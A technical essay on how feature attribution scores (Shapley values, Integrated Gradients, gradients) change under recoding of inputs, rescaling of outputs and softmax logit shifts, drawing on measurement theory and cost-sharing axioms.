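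The order is the same whether the bank reports log-odds or probabilities, so this ratio doesn't depend on that choice. An attribution method's scores can depend on it, and baseline Shapley values computed on the probabilities give debt about 1.56 times the score of income. The theorem supports the scores that a method computes on the additive scale, here the log-odds, but not necessarily the scores that the same method computes on another scale.

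It also clarifies the earlier example $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, where the two methods disagreed about how to divide an interaction of 90. According to Perline, Wright and Wainer's *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, the theory's central question is whether a monotonic rescaling can remove an interaction. Here the cube root removes it, turning the function into $x_1 + x_2$, with contributions of 5 and 1. If only the order of the outputs matters, the ratio is therefore 5, which matches Integrated Gradients and not the baseline Shapley value's 3.7, though Integrated Gradients does not always recover the additive ratio. If the outputs are amounts of money, the interaction is real, because taking the cube root changes the quantity being explained.

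### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Independence is the first of two cancellation conditions that decide whether an additive representation of two features is possible. It requires that if one income gives a higher output than another at one level of debt, it does so at every level of debt. On a chart that plots output against income, with a separate curve for each level of debt, the curves may not cross. A model that returns 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present, and 0 otherwise, violates independence because the first feature raises the output when the second is absent and lowers it when the second is present. No increasing transformation of the output can remove this reversal, because increasing transformations preserve order.

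The second is the Thomsen condition. In the notation above, with $\sim$ for equal outputs,

$$(a, z) \sim (c, y) \ \text{ and } \ (c, x) \sim (b, z) \implies (a, x) \sim (b, y)$$

Additivity requires it because, if we write both ties as sums and add them, the terms for $c$ and $z$ cancel, which leaves $u(a) + w(x) = u(b) + w(y)$.

The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2^2$ satisfies independence for positive features but breaks this condition. It returns 3 for both (3, 0) and (1, 1), and 7 for both (1, 2) and (7, 0). The condition then requires (3, 2) and (7, 1) to tie, but their outputs are 17 and 15. No rescaling of the output makes this model additive, so the order of its outputs alone doesn't determine how much each feature contributed. The similar function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ can be made additive, because adding 1 gives $(1 + x_1)(1 + x_2)$, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. An interaction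 term therefore doesn't by itself rule out an additive rescaling.

When three or more features affect the output, a continuous ordering has a continuous additive representation if independence covers combinations of features, as Wakker (1988) proves in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. Independence requires, for example, that when two applicants have the same credit history, their order does not depend on what that history is. Wakker also warns that continuity can have empirical consequences in combination with the other conditions, so it is not always the harmless technicality it appears to be.

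The warning matters for models because the outputs of decision trees jump and many features have only a few possible values. Suppose two yes-or-no features produce four outputs, in descending order: both present, only the first, only the second, neither. Contributions of 2 and 1 fit this order, but so do 10 and 1. We learn from the order that the first feature contributed more, but not how much more. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for uniqueness in finite cases and relates them to having enough independent ties.

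Psychologists have struggled to apply the theory because human data are noisy. Perline and colleagues tried it on 490 released prisoners, scored on nine items from their records. They used a program to search for the increasing transformation that came closest to making the data additive, and compared the result with a standard model that uses log-odds. The prisoners' scores from the two methods correlated at 0.997. But six of the nine items failed a test of whether their scores stayed the same across groups of prisoners, so the data were only roughly additive.

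A deterministic trained model is easier to test for additivity, because one clear violation refutes it, but passing the test at many points doesn't prove it. Large neural networks probably fail, because their usual design doesn't limit them to interactions that a rescaling can remove. The strict theorem doesn't apply to models that fail, so only the weaker argument from redescription remains.

### When the weights are the subject

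An engineer who wants to shrink or edit a network may object to the second premise, because she doesn't regard the network's weights as a convention. Suppose one network doubles its input, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by 3. Another multiplies its input by 6, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by 1. The two always give the same output. For a loan applicant, replacing one with the other is a redescription, but for the engineer they are different networks, and "the first weight is 2" is true of only one of them.

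Fewer transformations are admissible for the engineer's question. She can still renumber the units or save the file in another format, but she can't increase one weight and reduce another to compensate. More statements are therefore meaningful, including many about weights, though this doesn't make them statements about behaviour. The objection shows that premise two needs a stated subject, and that the same sentence can be meaningful for the engineer but not for the applicant.

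Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that every measurement claim declare the things measured, the number system, the map between them, and the group of transformations that leave the measurement the same. Perrier counts reading off a network's weights as direct measurement, but adds that their significance for the system's capabilities or behaviour may not be clear without further interpretation. The proposal is a sketch and does not discuss attribution scores. Its transformations act on the numbers that represent the measured things, as when metres are converted to feet. Changing the unit for income changes the gradient for income but not the gradient for debt, so a declaration for attribution scores would have to list changes to the model's description and what each does to every score.

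A single search of the arXiv preprint server found no work that applies the full criterion to attribution scores. The closest is Sundararajan and Najmi's affine scale invariance, which tests methods rather than statements and covers only the units and zero points of features. Sarpong and Commey use "meaningful" more loosely when they call attribution results "meaningful only relative to the mathematical assumptions under which they are defined". *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses admissible transformations to measure how far an explanation drifts. Its invariance result concerns reliability scores for methods. It proves that the order of methods by average drift stays the same under a linear rescaling of the distance between explanations, though not under every increasing rescaling.

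### Four reasons why a score changes

Two reports on one applicant can disagree for four different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Source of variation | Example | What a statement needs |
|---|---|---|
| A redescription | The gradient for credit history falls from 0.10 to about 0.008 when the bank counts in months | The same truth value in both versions |
| A choice that changes the question | Debt scores −1.2 against a successful applicant who owes 10 thousand dollars, and −0.3 against an average one who owes 25 thousand | The choice, stated |
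| Estimation error | For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, three randomly drawn orders give the first feature 155; the exact Shapley value is 170 | A margin of error |
| A different model | The same applicant's debt scores −0.9 after retraining | The model, named |

Confusing them leads to bad conclusions. Someone who treats the choice of comparison applicant as a redescription will decide that the size of debt's contribution is meaningless, although −1.2 and −0.3 are correct answers to two different questions. Someone who mistakes a redescription for estimation error might average the gradients 0.10 and 0.008 and get a number that is correct under neither description.

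Retraining is the most disputed case. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) separates legitimate variants of a measurement from changes that redefine its target, such as measuring surface temperature instead of air temperature. She counts a new training run as a legitimate variant and treats systematic disagreement between runs as a failure of measurement. This is reasonable for the models she studies, which serve as measuring instruments. In attribution, however, the model is the thing being measured, so a retrained model is a new object, and its attribution scores may differ without any failure of measurement.

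*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes a check for pairs of equally good models whose explanations rank different features highest. It tests whether each model is more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other model's. If so, both explanations can be right.

Changing units before training can also produce a different model. Many training procedures penalize large weights, and a weight of 0.04 per thousand dollars receives a different penalty from the equivalent weight of 0.00004 per dollar. Converting the units of a finished model, by contrast, only redescribes it.

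Switching from log-odds to probabilities is a redescription for a bank that only wants to know how its model ranks applicants, but it changes the question for an applicant who asks by how many percentage points her debt lowered her predicted probability.

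## Changing the units and coding of the inputs

When the bank recodes a feature, it replaces each value $x_i$ with a new value $u_i = h_i(x_i)$ and adjusts the model to match. If $h_i$ is one-to-one, the new numbers contain the same information as the old ones, and the adjusted model is

$$\tilde f(u) = f\bigl(h^{-1}(u)\bigr)$$

When the inputs are recoded, the new model converts the new values back and then does what the old model did, so the recoding just describes the same model differently. Changing the unit multiplies the feature by a constant, $u_i = c\,x_i$, and moving the zero point adds a constant, $u_i = x_i + d$. Other recodings, such as taking logarithms, are nonlinear. This section keeps the scale of the output fixed, since changing it raises separate questions.

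### Units and zero points

A gradient is a rate of change, so moving an input's zero point does not affect it, but changing the unit so that the input's values are multiplied by $c$ divides the gradient by $c$. A change of unit can therefore reverse a ranking by gradient, as it does when credit history switches between years and months. Similarly, storing debt in dollars but income in thousands would move debt below income. Only the sign is sure to stay the same, provided that $c$ is positive. Units are less of a problem for images because all pixels share one. Storing brightness from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 multiplies every gradient by 255, so their order and ratios stay the same.

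Analysts often divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that each slope measures how much the model's output changes for a typical difference between people. The ranking of features then no longer depends on units, but it does depend on who is in the data. For example, the slope for income is smaller when the applicants have very similar incomes.

In gradient times input, the unit cancels:

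$$c\,x_i \cdot \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Moving a feature's zero point changes its score, because adding $d$ to the feature adds $d$ times the slope to the score. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.1 per degree Celsius. At 20°C, temperature scores 20 × 0.1 = 2.0. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68 degrees and the slope is 0.1/1.8, so the score is 3.78. In kelvins, the score is 29.3. Even the sign can change: at −5°C, the score is −0.5 in Celsius and +1.28 in Fahrenheit. Yes-or-no features have the same problem. A renter's score equals the slope if the bank codes renters as 1, but it is zero if the bank codes them as 0, however much renting affects the model's output.

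Integrated Gradients instead multiplies the average slope by the input's distance from the baseline. If we convert the baseline the same way as the input, $d$ cancels in the subtraction and $c$ cancels as before. The line between baseline and input stays straight and its halfway point stays halfway, so the average slope covers the same cases. This also holds for negative $c$, so the bank can swap the codes for renters and homeowners without changing the scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that, by changing units and zero points, we can turn any comparison in which all features differ into one that runs from all zeros to all ones. A method that adds up slopes along a path and doesn't depend on units or zero points must therefore use the same shape of path every time.

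### Recodings that bend the scale

Take $f = x_1x_2$, with both features going from 0 to 1. Along the line each slope equals $\alpha$, which averages 1/2, so Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. Now record the first feature as its square root, $u_1 = \sqrt{x_1}$. The model becomes $u_1^2x_2$, the endpoints are still 0 and 1, and the scores are

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha \cdot \alpha\, d\alpha = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{3}$$

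Taking the square root of the first feature changes the scores from equal to two-to-one in its favor, although the model returns the same output for every input. The straight line in the new coding is a curve in the old one, with $x_1 = \alpha^2$ and $x_2 = \alpha$. On that curve, the first feature rises mostly when the second is already high, which is when changes in the first feature affect the output most. If we take the square root of the second feature instead, the second feature gets the higher score.

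Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend unequal splits of this kind. For a function like $x_1^{100}x_2$, Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of the change. They find this equitable and call the Shapley value's equal split naive given the structure of the function. But if we record $z = x_1^{100}$ as the feature, the function becomes $zx_2$ and Integrated Gradients also splits the change equally. The exponent depends on how the feature is coded, so they need a reason to prefer one coding to the other.

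This difficulty does not arise in a model without interactions, which is a sum of functions of single features. Integrated Gradients then gives each feature the change in its own function, however the feature is coded. If the bank recorded the logarithm of income instead, income would still score −0.8.

The baseline Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 in both versions of the example. Its formula uses the model's output only at points where each feature's value comes from either the input or the baseline, and a one-to-one recoding of a feature doesn't change the output at any of these points. The recoding doesn't have to preserve order, so the scores are the same whether the bank numbers regions alphabetically or by size.

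Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two methods agree for every choice of input and baseline if and only if the function is a sum of two parts, one in which no feature has an exponent above 1 and one that adds up functions of single features. The function $x_1x_2$ has this form, but $u_1^2x_2$ doesn't. Agreement between the two methods on a model therefore doesn't show that their scores are robust to recoding.

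SHAP's original value function, which averages the output over cases that share the known feature values, has the same invariance. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove this for smooth invertible recodings. An income and its logarithm each determine the other, so the averages cover the same cases whichever one the model uses.

Estimation can break this invariance. Few applicants have exactly the same income, so Sundararajan and Najmi tried averaging over people within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. Incomes of 20 and 40 thousand are as far apart as incomes of 200 and 220 thousand, but after taking logarithms the first pair is about seven times as far apart as the second, so the coding affects which people are averaged together. Amoukou and colleagues divide each feature's values into ten groups of equal size. These groups depend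 only on the order of the values, so no increasing recoding changes them.

Whether changing the units or coding affects LIME's scores depends on how the user sets it up. If LIME switches whole features on and off and measures closeness by the number of switches, it uses the same mixtures as the Shapley value, and recoding doesn't change the scores. If the user measures closeness in the features' own units, going from thousands of dollars to dollars makes every change in income 1,000 times larger, so the fit gives almost all its weight to altered inputs with nearly the original income. If the linear model also takes raw feature values, its coefficients depend on the units as gradients do.

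| Score | New unit | New zero point | Other one-to-one recoding of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Gradient times input | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline recoded too | Same | Same | Can change if features interact |
| Baseline Shapley value, baseline recoded too | Same | Same | Same |
| SHAP with exact conditional averages, data recoded too | Same | Same | Same |

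### Axioms from cost sharing

Economists encountered this problem before machine learning researchers did. In a cost-sharing problem, several agents demand quantities of different goods, a function gives the cost of meeting all the demands, and the agents must split that cost. The demands correspond to features, zero demand to the baseline, and the cost function to the model. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients is what economists call Aumann-Shapley pricing, and the baseline Shapley value is their Shapley-Shubik method.

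*Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, working paper 1995, journal version 1999) compares methods that satisfy two basic axioms. Additivity requires that if the cost is the sum of two costs, each agent's share is the sum of the two shares. Dummy requires that an agent whose demand never affects the cost pays nothing. Adding scale invariance (the shares don't depend on the units of the goods) and demand monotonicity (nobody pays less for demanding more) leads to methods that average over orders of arrival, of which Shapley-Shubik is the one that treats all agents alike. Adding scale invariance and average cost pricing (shares are proportional to demands whenever the cost depends only on total demand) leads to Aumann-Shapley pricing.

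Scale invariance covers only changes of unit. Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, proposed a stronger axiom, ordinality, under which the shares must stay the same for essentially every increasing transformation of the measuring scales. He used it to characterize the Shapley-Shubik method. Wang and Zhu (2002), in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing*, repeat his example of a cost that depends on how far two locations, A and B, are from a destination:

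$$C = t_1 + \sqrt{t_2} + t_1\sqrt{t_2}$$

When both distances equal 1, the cost is 3, and under Aumann-Shapley pricing location A pays 5/3 and location B pays 4/3. If we measure the journeys by time instead of distance, the cost function becomes $t_1 + t_2 + t_1t_2$, and each location pays 3/2.

Wang and Zhu report that no method can combine ordinality with average cost pricing while also satisfying additivity and dummy. They therefore give up additivity and extend a method that Sprumont had defined for two agents. The method first rescales each good so that, as demand grows in proportion, one more unit of any good always costs 1. It then divides the cost in proportion to the rescaled demands. In the example, it charges each location 3/2 under either coding. Losing additivity would be a serious drawback for models, because many are averages of smaller ones, such as decision trees, and we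 could no longer average the trees' scores to get the score for the whole model.

Sundararajan and Najmi extended the cost-sharing theorems to models. Affine scale invariance lets them shift the baseline to zero and flip the sign of any feature that would otherwise decrease from the baseline to the input. They then add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases when a feature increases. The sum and the linear function could both be cost functions, and the model is the first minus the second. By linearity, the model's scores are therefore the cost shares for the sum minus those for the linear function. They concluded that the theorems single out the baseline Shapley value and Integrated Gradients for models too.

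*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) describes a gap in the step from cost sharing to feature attribution. The cost-sharing theorems consider only methods that never give an agent a negative share. Attribution methods may give negative scores, so methods that the economists excluded can also satisfy the axioms. One such method adds up slopes along a path that doubles back on itself. The uniqueness claims hold once we add non-decreasing positivity, an axiom under which no score is negative if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. One of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's four characterizations of Integrated Gradients combines this axiom with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and proportionality (the counterpart of average cost pricing).

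They concede that proportionality seems more sensible for cost sharing than for attribution. We can add up the dollars of several investors, but an applicant's income plus her years of credit history is not a quantity of anything. The theorem also requires invariance only to changes in units and zero points. This is too weak for a feature such as a satisfaction rating from 1 to 7, where only the order of the values may mean anything. A statement about the size of that feature's Integrated Gradients score is justified only if there is a reason to treat the steps between ratings as equal.

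### A constant added to every pixel

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested how changing the zero point of the inputs affects explanations of images. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. A neuron in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, so if the input becomes $x + m$, changing the constant $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$ cancels the shift exactly. The two networks differ only in these constants, give the same outputs for corresponding images, and classify 98.3% of them correctly.

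The two networks had identical gradients, but gradient times input produced different heatmaps for them. Integrated Gradients produced matching heatmaps when the baseline was a black image, but not when it was all zeros, because zero means black for the first network and white for the second.

Kindermans and colleagues then added an image of checkered boxes to every digit instead of a constant. The boxes appeared in the heatmaps for gradient times input and for Integrated Gradients with either baseline. Their "black" baseline set every pixel to the lowest value in the data, which no longer represented a black picture after the shift. They also started with a hand-drawn cat and calculated a shift that would make gradient times input show the cat as the explanation of a digit.

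Kindermans and colleagues conclude that numerous methods are unreliable. That is fair for gradient times input, since adding an irrelevant constant to the inputs can produce almost any heatmap. The case against Integrated Gradients is weaker. If the analyst adds the same constant to the baseline as to the images, the difference between image and baseline doesn't change, and neither do the scores. In the failing cases, the images shifted but the baseline didn't, so the two heatmaps were based on different comparisons. The experiment does show how easily this happens with software that uses a baseline of zero by default. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data, which gives everyone the same zero point but, as they acknowledge, doesn't protect against every transformation.

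### One-hot codes for DNA

Networks that process DNA usually receive four numbers for each position, one each for the letters A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the other three are 0, which is called one-hot coding. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input is then the slope for the letter present.

That slope contains an arbitrary constant. In every real sequence, the four numbers at a position add up to 1, so we can add

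$$k\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

to the model without changing its output for any real sequence. All four slopes at that position rise by $k$. The training data never contain a position with two letters or none, so they can't determine $k$, which may also differ between positions and between sequences. Suppose the slopes at one position are 0.9 for A, 0.3 for C, 0.1 for G and 0.3 for T, and the sequence has an A there. Gradient times input is 0.9. With $k = -1$ it is −0.1, so the sign has flipped although the network classifies every sequence as before.

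Majdandzic and colleagues proposed a correction for such networks, which is to subtract the mean of the four slopes from each:

$$\tilde s_b = s_b - \frac{s_A + s_C + s_G + s_T}{4}$$

If every slope rises by $k$, so does the mean, and the difference between each slope and the mean stays the same. In the example the mean is 0.4, and A gets 0.5 whatever $k$ is. The corrected score for the letter present equals gradient times input with a baseline of one quarter of each letter, so it compares that letter with an equal mixture of all four. A geneticist could instead weight the letters by how often they occur. If A and T each make up 30% of the genome and C and G 20%, the weighted mean is 0.44 and A scores 0.46. Both versions remove $k$, because the weights add up to 1. A statement about the corrected score therefore needs to specify the mixture, whereas the difference between the slopes for A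 and C is 0.6 under any mixture.

### Codings that merge values

Analysts often replace exact ages with ranges. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects SHAP scores in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. They used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia and a boosted-tree model that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. In one case, they kept the model fixed, divided ages into 12 ranges, and replaced a person's age with the median age of their range. Age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. When they retrained the model on ages in 5 or 10 ranges, the rank of age changed by up to 20 places for some people.

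Hwang and colleagues warn that a lender could use this to hide discrimination from an auditor. They used a program to find the ranges that made age look least important, then checked whether the scores still added up to the model's original decision. In the income data, the scores did so for 89% to 95% of people, depending on the number of ranges. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and the scores still matched at least 98% of decisions.

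These results are consistent with the invariance of Shapley values, because grouping values into ranges is not a one-to-one recoding. A 30-year-old and a 33-year-old may both enter the explanation as 32, and the scores then explain the prediction for a 32-year-old. Retraining adds another difference because it replaces the model. The warning to auditors still applies, but an auditor who receives recoded data can run the original model on the original data and compare the outputs person by person. Comparing only the final decisions is too lenient, as the 98% figure shows.

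### Splitting and grouping features

Changing the list of features can also change the attribution scores. Suppose $x_2$ in the model $x_1x_2$ is weekly income, and the bank stores it as an hourly wage $a$ and a number of hours $b$, each ranging from 0 to 1, with $x_2 = ab$. The model is now $x_1ab$. The baseline Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give each of the three features 1/3, so income's total share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 even though the model's outputs are unchanged. With gradient times input, the total for income also rises, from 1 to 2.

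Splits are less harmful when the parts add up to the original input, as a mortgage and other debts add up to total debt. The slope for each part equals the slope for the total, so the Integrated Gradients scores of the parts add up to the old score. Sprumont (2004), in *Aumann-Shapley Pricing*, showed that for goods in indivisible units, the Aumann-Shapley method is the only one that satisfies additivity, dummy and this property, which means that agents never gain by splitting or merging their demands.

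Splitting one feature into parts can change another feature's baseline Shapley value. For $x_1x_2^2$, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, each feature scores 1/2. Suppose we replace $x_2$ with two equal parts that add up to it. Switching on $x_1$ then adds 0, 1/4 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both of the parts are already on. These three cases are equally likely, so the score of $x_1$ falls to 5/12 and the two parts together get 7/12.

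Sundararajan and Najmi, and also Sun and Sundararajan, explain that the Shapley value approaches Integrated Gradients as every feature is split into smaller and smaller equal steps. This explains why the two methods have different weaknesses. Integrated Gradients depends on how each feature is scaled, because equal steps in income are not equal steps in its logarithm. The baseline Shapley value takes each feature in one step, so it depends on how many features there are.

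Combining features can even reverse the sign of an attribution score. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search pages and on other websites. The price per click doubles from 1 to 2 dollars on search pages and from 1 to 2 cents on other websites. The number of cheap clicks rises from 100 to 10,000, while the number of expensive ones stays at 100. Total spending rises from 101 to 400 dollars, but the average price per click falls from about 50 cents to 4. If the features are total clicks and average price, average price scores about −2,397 dollars. If each kind of click has its own features, the two prices together score +150.50 dollars. Sun and Sundararajan recommend the second analysis, which agrees with the fact that both prices rose.

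Such a reversal can occur in the bank's own model without any loss of information. Suppose the bank replaces debt with income minus debt. Its formula of 0.04 times income minus 0.06 times debt becomes −0.02 times income plus 0.06 times the new feature, and every applicant gets the same output. But income now scores +0.4 for the declined applicant instead of −0.8. Lowering income in the first formula leaves debt unchanged, while lowering it in the second, with the new feature held fixed, means debt falls by the same amount. So whether income "counted against the applicant" depends on which other features the bank uses with it.

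One-hot coding turns a single categorical feature into several columns. Many analysts add up the columns' Shapley values to get a score for the original feature, as Hwang and colleagues do for race. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls this practice "a common misconception". Amoukou and colleagues show that it goes wrong because each extra column is another player in the game, which changes the scores of all the other features too. In their simulated example, the sum often had the opposite sign to the original feature's true Shapley value.

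One remedy is to switch all the columns of a category on or off together, which gives the category the same score it would have as a single column. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) does this for tree models by treating a set of features as one "super-feature", and *groupShapley* (2021) does it for groups of any kind. The right group is obvious for one-hot columns because they record a single fact. It is less obvious whether wage and hours are one feature or two, or whether mortgage and other debts belong together. Grouping wage and hours brings income back to 1/2, so a report that ranks features by Shapley value should state the groups along with the baseline.

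## Changing the scale of the model's output

The bank can report the result of its model's calculation as log-odds, a probability, credit-score points, or a yes or no. An attribution method explains whichever of these the analyst picks, and the attribution scores for two of them can differ by more than a change of units.

### Points, log-odds and swapped classes

The simplest change multiplies the output by a positive constant $a$ and adds a constant $b$. A Shapley value is an average of differences between outputs, so $b$ cancels and $a$ comes out as a factor. In Integrated Gradients, $b$ has no slope and $a$ multiplies every slope. Both methods therefore give

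$$\tilde f = a f + b \implies \tilde\phi_i = a\,\phi_i$$

Suppose the bank switches to credit-score points, with 20 points for every doubling of the odds. This multiplies the log-odds by $20/\ln 2$, about 28.9. Debt now scores −34.6 instead of −1.2, income −23.1 and credit history −14.4. Debt still counts one and a half times as much as income and still accounts for 48% of the gap. But "debt is the only feature with a score below −1" is now false, because all three scores are below −1. To keep the statement true, the bank has to convert the threshold to −28.9 points.

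If $a$ is negative, every score changes sign. Debt has a score of −1.2 for the log-odds of approval and +1.2 for the log-odds of refusal, so a statement about a score's sign has to name the class.

### Curved changes

Probability increases nonlinearly with log-odds. Going from log-odds of 0 to 1 raises the probability by 23 percentage points, while going from 4 to 5 raises it by only about 1.

Changing the scale has little effect on the bank's scores because its model is additive in log-odds. Integrated Gradients on the probability gives −26.3 percentage points for debt, −17.6 for income and −11.0 for credit history, in the same ratios as before. The baseline Shapley values are −27.0, −17.3 and −10.5, which give the ratio of 1.56 between debt and income.

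A model with interactions can fare much worse. Suppose a spam filter looks for two words, A and B.

| Words present | Log-odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| A | 1 | 0.731 |
| B | 4 | 0.982 |
| A and B | 2.5 | 0.924 |

On its own, word A raises the log-odds by 1. When B is already there, A lowers them by 1.5. The Shapley value of A is the average of the two effects, −0.25. In probabilities the same two effects are +0.231 and −0.058, which average +0.087. So "word A counted against spam" is true in log-odds and false in probabilities, although the filter treats every message exactly as before. The harmful effect of A occurs where the probability is already close to 1 and has little room to move, so the conversion shrinks it far more than the helpful effect. (If A raised the output in both orders, no increasing change could make its score negative.)

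Integrated Gradients has the same weakness. The function $f = x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.5\,x_1x_2$ takes the four log-odds in the table at its corners, and the first feature scores −0.25 there too. To explain the probability $p$ instead, the method adds up the slopes

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at the start of the line, where the first feature raises the output, and 0.07 at the end, where it lowers it. The score is about +0.008.

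With only two features, the order of the Shapley values is safe even when a sign is not. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves

$$\phi_A - \phi_B = v(A) - v(B)$$

An increasing change of the output can't reverse the order of $v(A)$ and $v(B)$, so it can't reverse the order of the scores. It also preserves their ranking by absolute value, which depends on the sign of $\phi_A^2 - \phi_B^2$, the product of the scores' sum and difference. By completeness the sum is $v(AB) - v(\varnothing)$, and an increasing change can't alter the sign of either the sum or the difference.

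A third feature removes this protection, because the difference becomes an average of two comparisons, one without C and one with it:

$$\phi_A - \phi_B = \tfrac12\bigl(v(A) - v(B)\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(v(AC) - v(BC)\bigr)$$

The two comparisons can give opposite results, and applying a curve to the model's output can change which of them is larger. Suppose the filter looks for three words.

| Words present | None | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
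|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.989 | 0.982 |

Word A adds 1 more to the log-odds than word B when C is absent, but B adds 1.5 more than A when C is present. B therefore scores higher in log-odds, at 0.75 against 0.50. In probabilities, A's lead without C is 0.231 and B's lead with C is only 0.036, so A scores higher, at 0.125 against 0.028. Changing the scale reverses the ranking and changes the ratio of A's score to B's from two thirds to about four and a half.

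Gradients avoid this problem, although they depend on the units of the inputs. At a single input, a smooth increasing change of the output multiplies all the slopes by the same positive number, so the signs, order and ratios of gradients, and of gradient times input, don't change. Only methods that combine outputs or slopes from several points can reorder the features. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) gives an example consistent with this. It compares an image classifier's heatmaps for the probability of a class with those for the logarithm of that probability. The two versions looked nearly the same for Grad-CAM, which uses slopes at the image, but differed for a variant that adds up slopes along a path from a baseline.

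### The softmax shift

A classifier with many classes has a further degree of freedom in its output. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount is a quantity $g(x)$ that varies from input to input:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

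A constant shift cancels from every attribution score, but a shift that depends on the input does not cancel if the analyst explains a single logit. Suppose a classifier has a cat logit of $3x_1 + x_2$ and a dog logit of $x_1 + 2x_2$, where both features go from 0 to 1. The scores for the cat logit are 3 and 1. Subtracting $4x_1$ from both logits leaves every image's probabilities unchanged, but the scores become −1 and 1. Neither pair of scores describes the classification well. The difference between the logits is $2x_1 - x_2$ in both versions, so the first feature favours "cat" and the second favours "dog".

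Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that, because $g$ can be any function, the gradients of a single logit can be changed arbitrarily without affecting the classifier. They call individual logits "meaningless on their own", but much of the work on heatmaps uses them.

It is then puzzling that heatmaps from single logits so often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also contains information about how typical an image is of its class. If we read $e^{z_c}$ as proportional to the joint probability of the image and the class, then $g$ changes how common the image is overall without changing the choice of class. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks whose implied distribution of images was closer to the real one. The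 gradients became more structured and more explanatory, but accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Pushing the distribution the other way had the opposite effect on the gradients. A single logit's scores may therefore reflect what typical images look like, but they don't support a statement about why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

The remedy is to explain a quantity that the probabilities determine. Lerma and Lucas derive the slope of a class probability, which we can write as

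$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

Because the probabilities sum to 1, a common shift adds the same amount to both terms in the brackets and cancels. The DNA correction worked the same way, by subtracting a weighted mean from each slope. Lerma and Lucas conclude that Integrated Gradients must use probabilities only. Their argument rules out single logits but leaves other options, including log-probabilities and differences between two logits. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows that a difference between two logits is also directly linked to training, because it equals the difference between the two classes' cross-entropy losses, and training reduces cross-entropy loss.

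*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses another safe quantity for language models, where each class is a possible next token (a word or part of one). This quantity is the logit of the token being explained minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the target token's raw logit is near −100, which distorts any scores that start from it.

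The shift doesn't affect any of these quantities, but a feature can raise one and lower another. Suppose an animal classifier has ten classes and starts with equal logits. One feature then adds 1 to the logit for "cat", 3 to the logit for "fox" and nothing to the other eight.

| Output explained | Score of the feature | Changes with a common shift |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of cat | +1 | Yes |
| Cat minus dog | +1 | No |
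| Cat minus the mean of all ten logits | +0.6 | No |
| Cat minus fox | −2 | No |
| Log-odds of cat against the other nine | −0.14 | No |
| Log-probability of cat | −0.13 | No |
| Probability of cat | −0.012 | No |

The feature makes "cat" more likely relative to "dog" but lowers its overall probability from 10% to 8.8%. Chen and colleagues say that subtracting the mean makes the score measure how much a token's probability rises, but the third row shows that this can fail when another likely class gains more. The mean counts all ten classes equally, whereas the probability gives more weight to the likely ones. A person asking "why cat and not fox?" needs the fourth row, and someone asking "why cat?" needs one of the last three.

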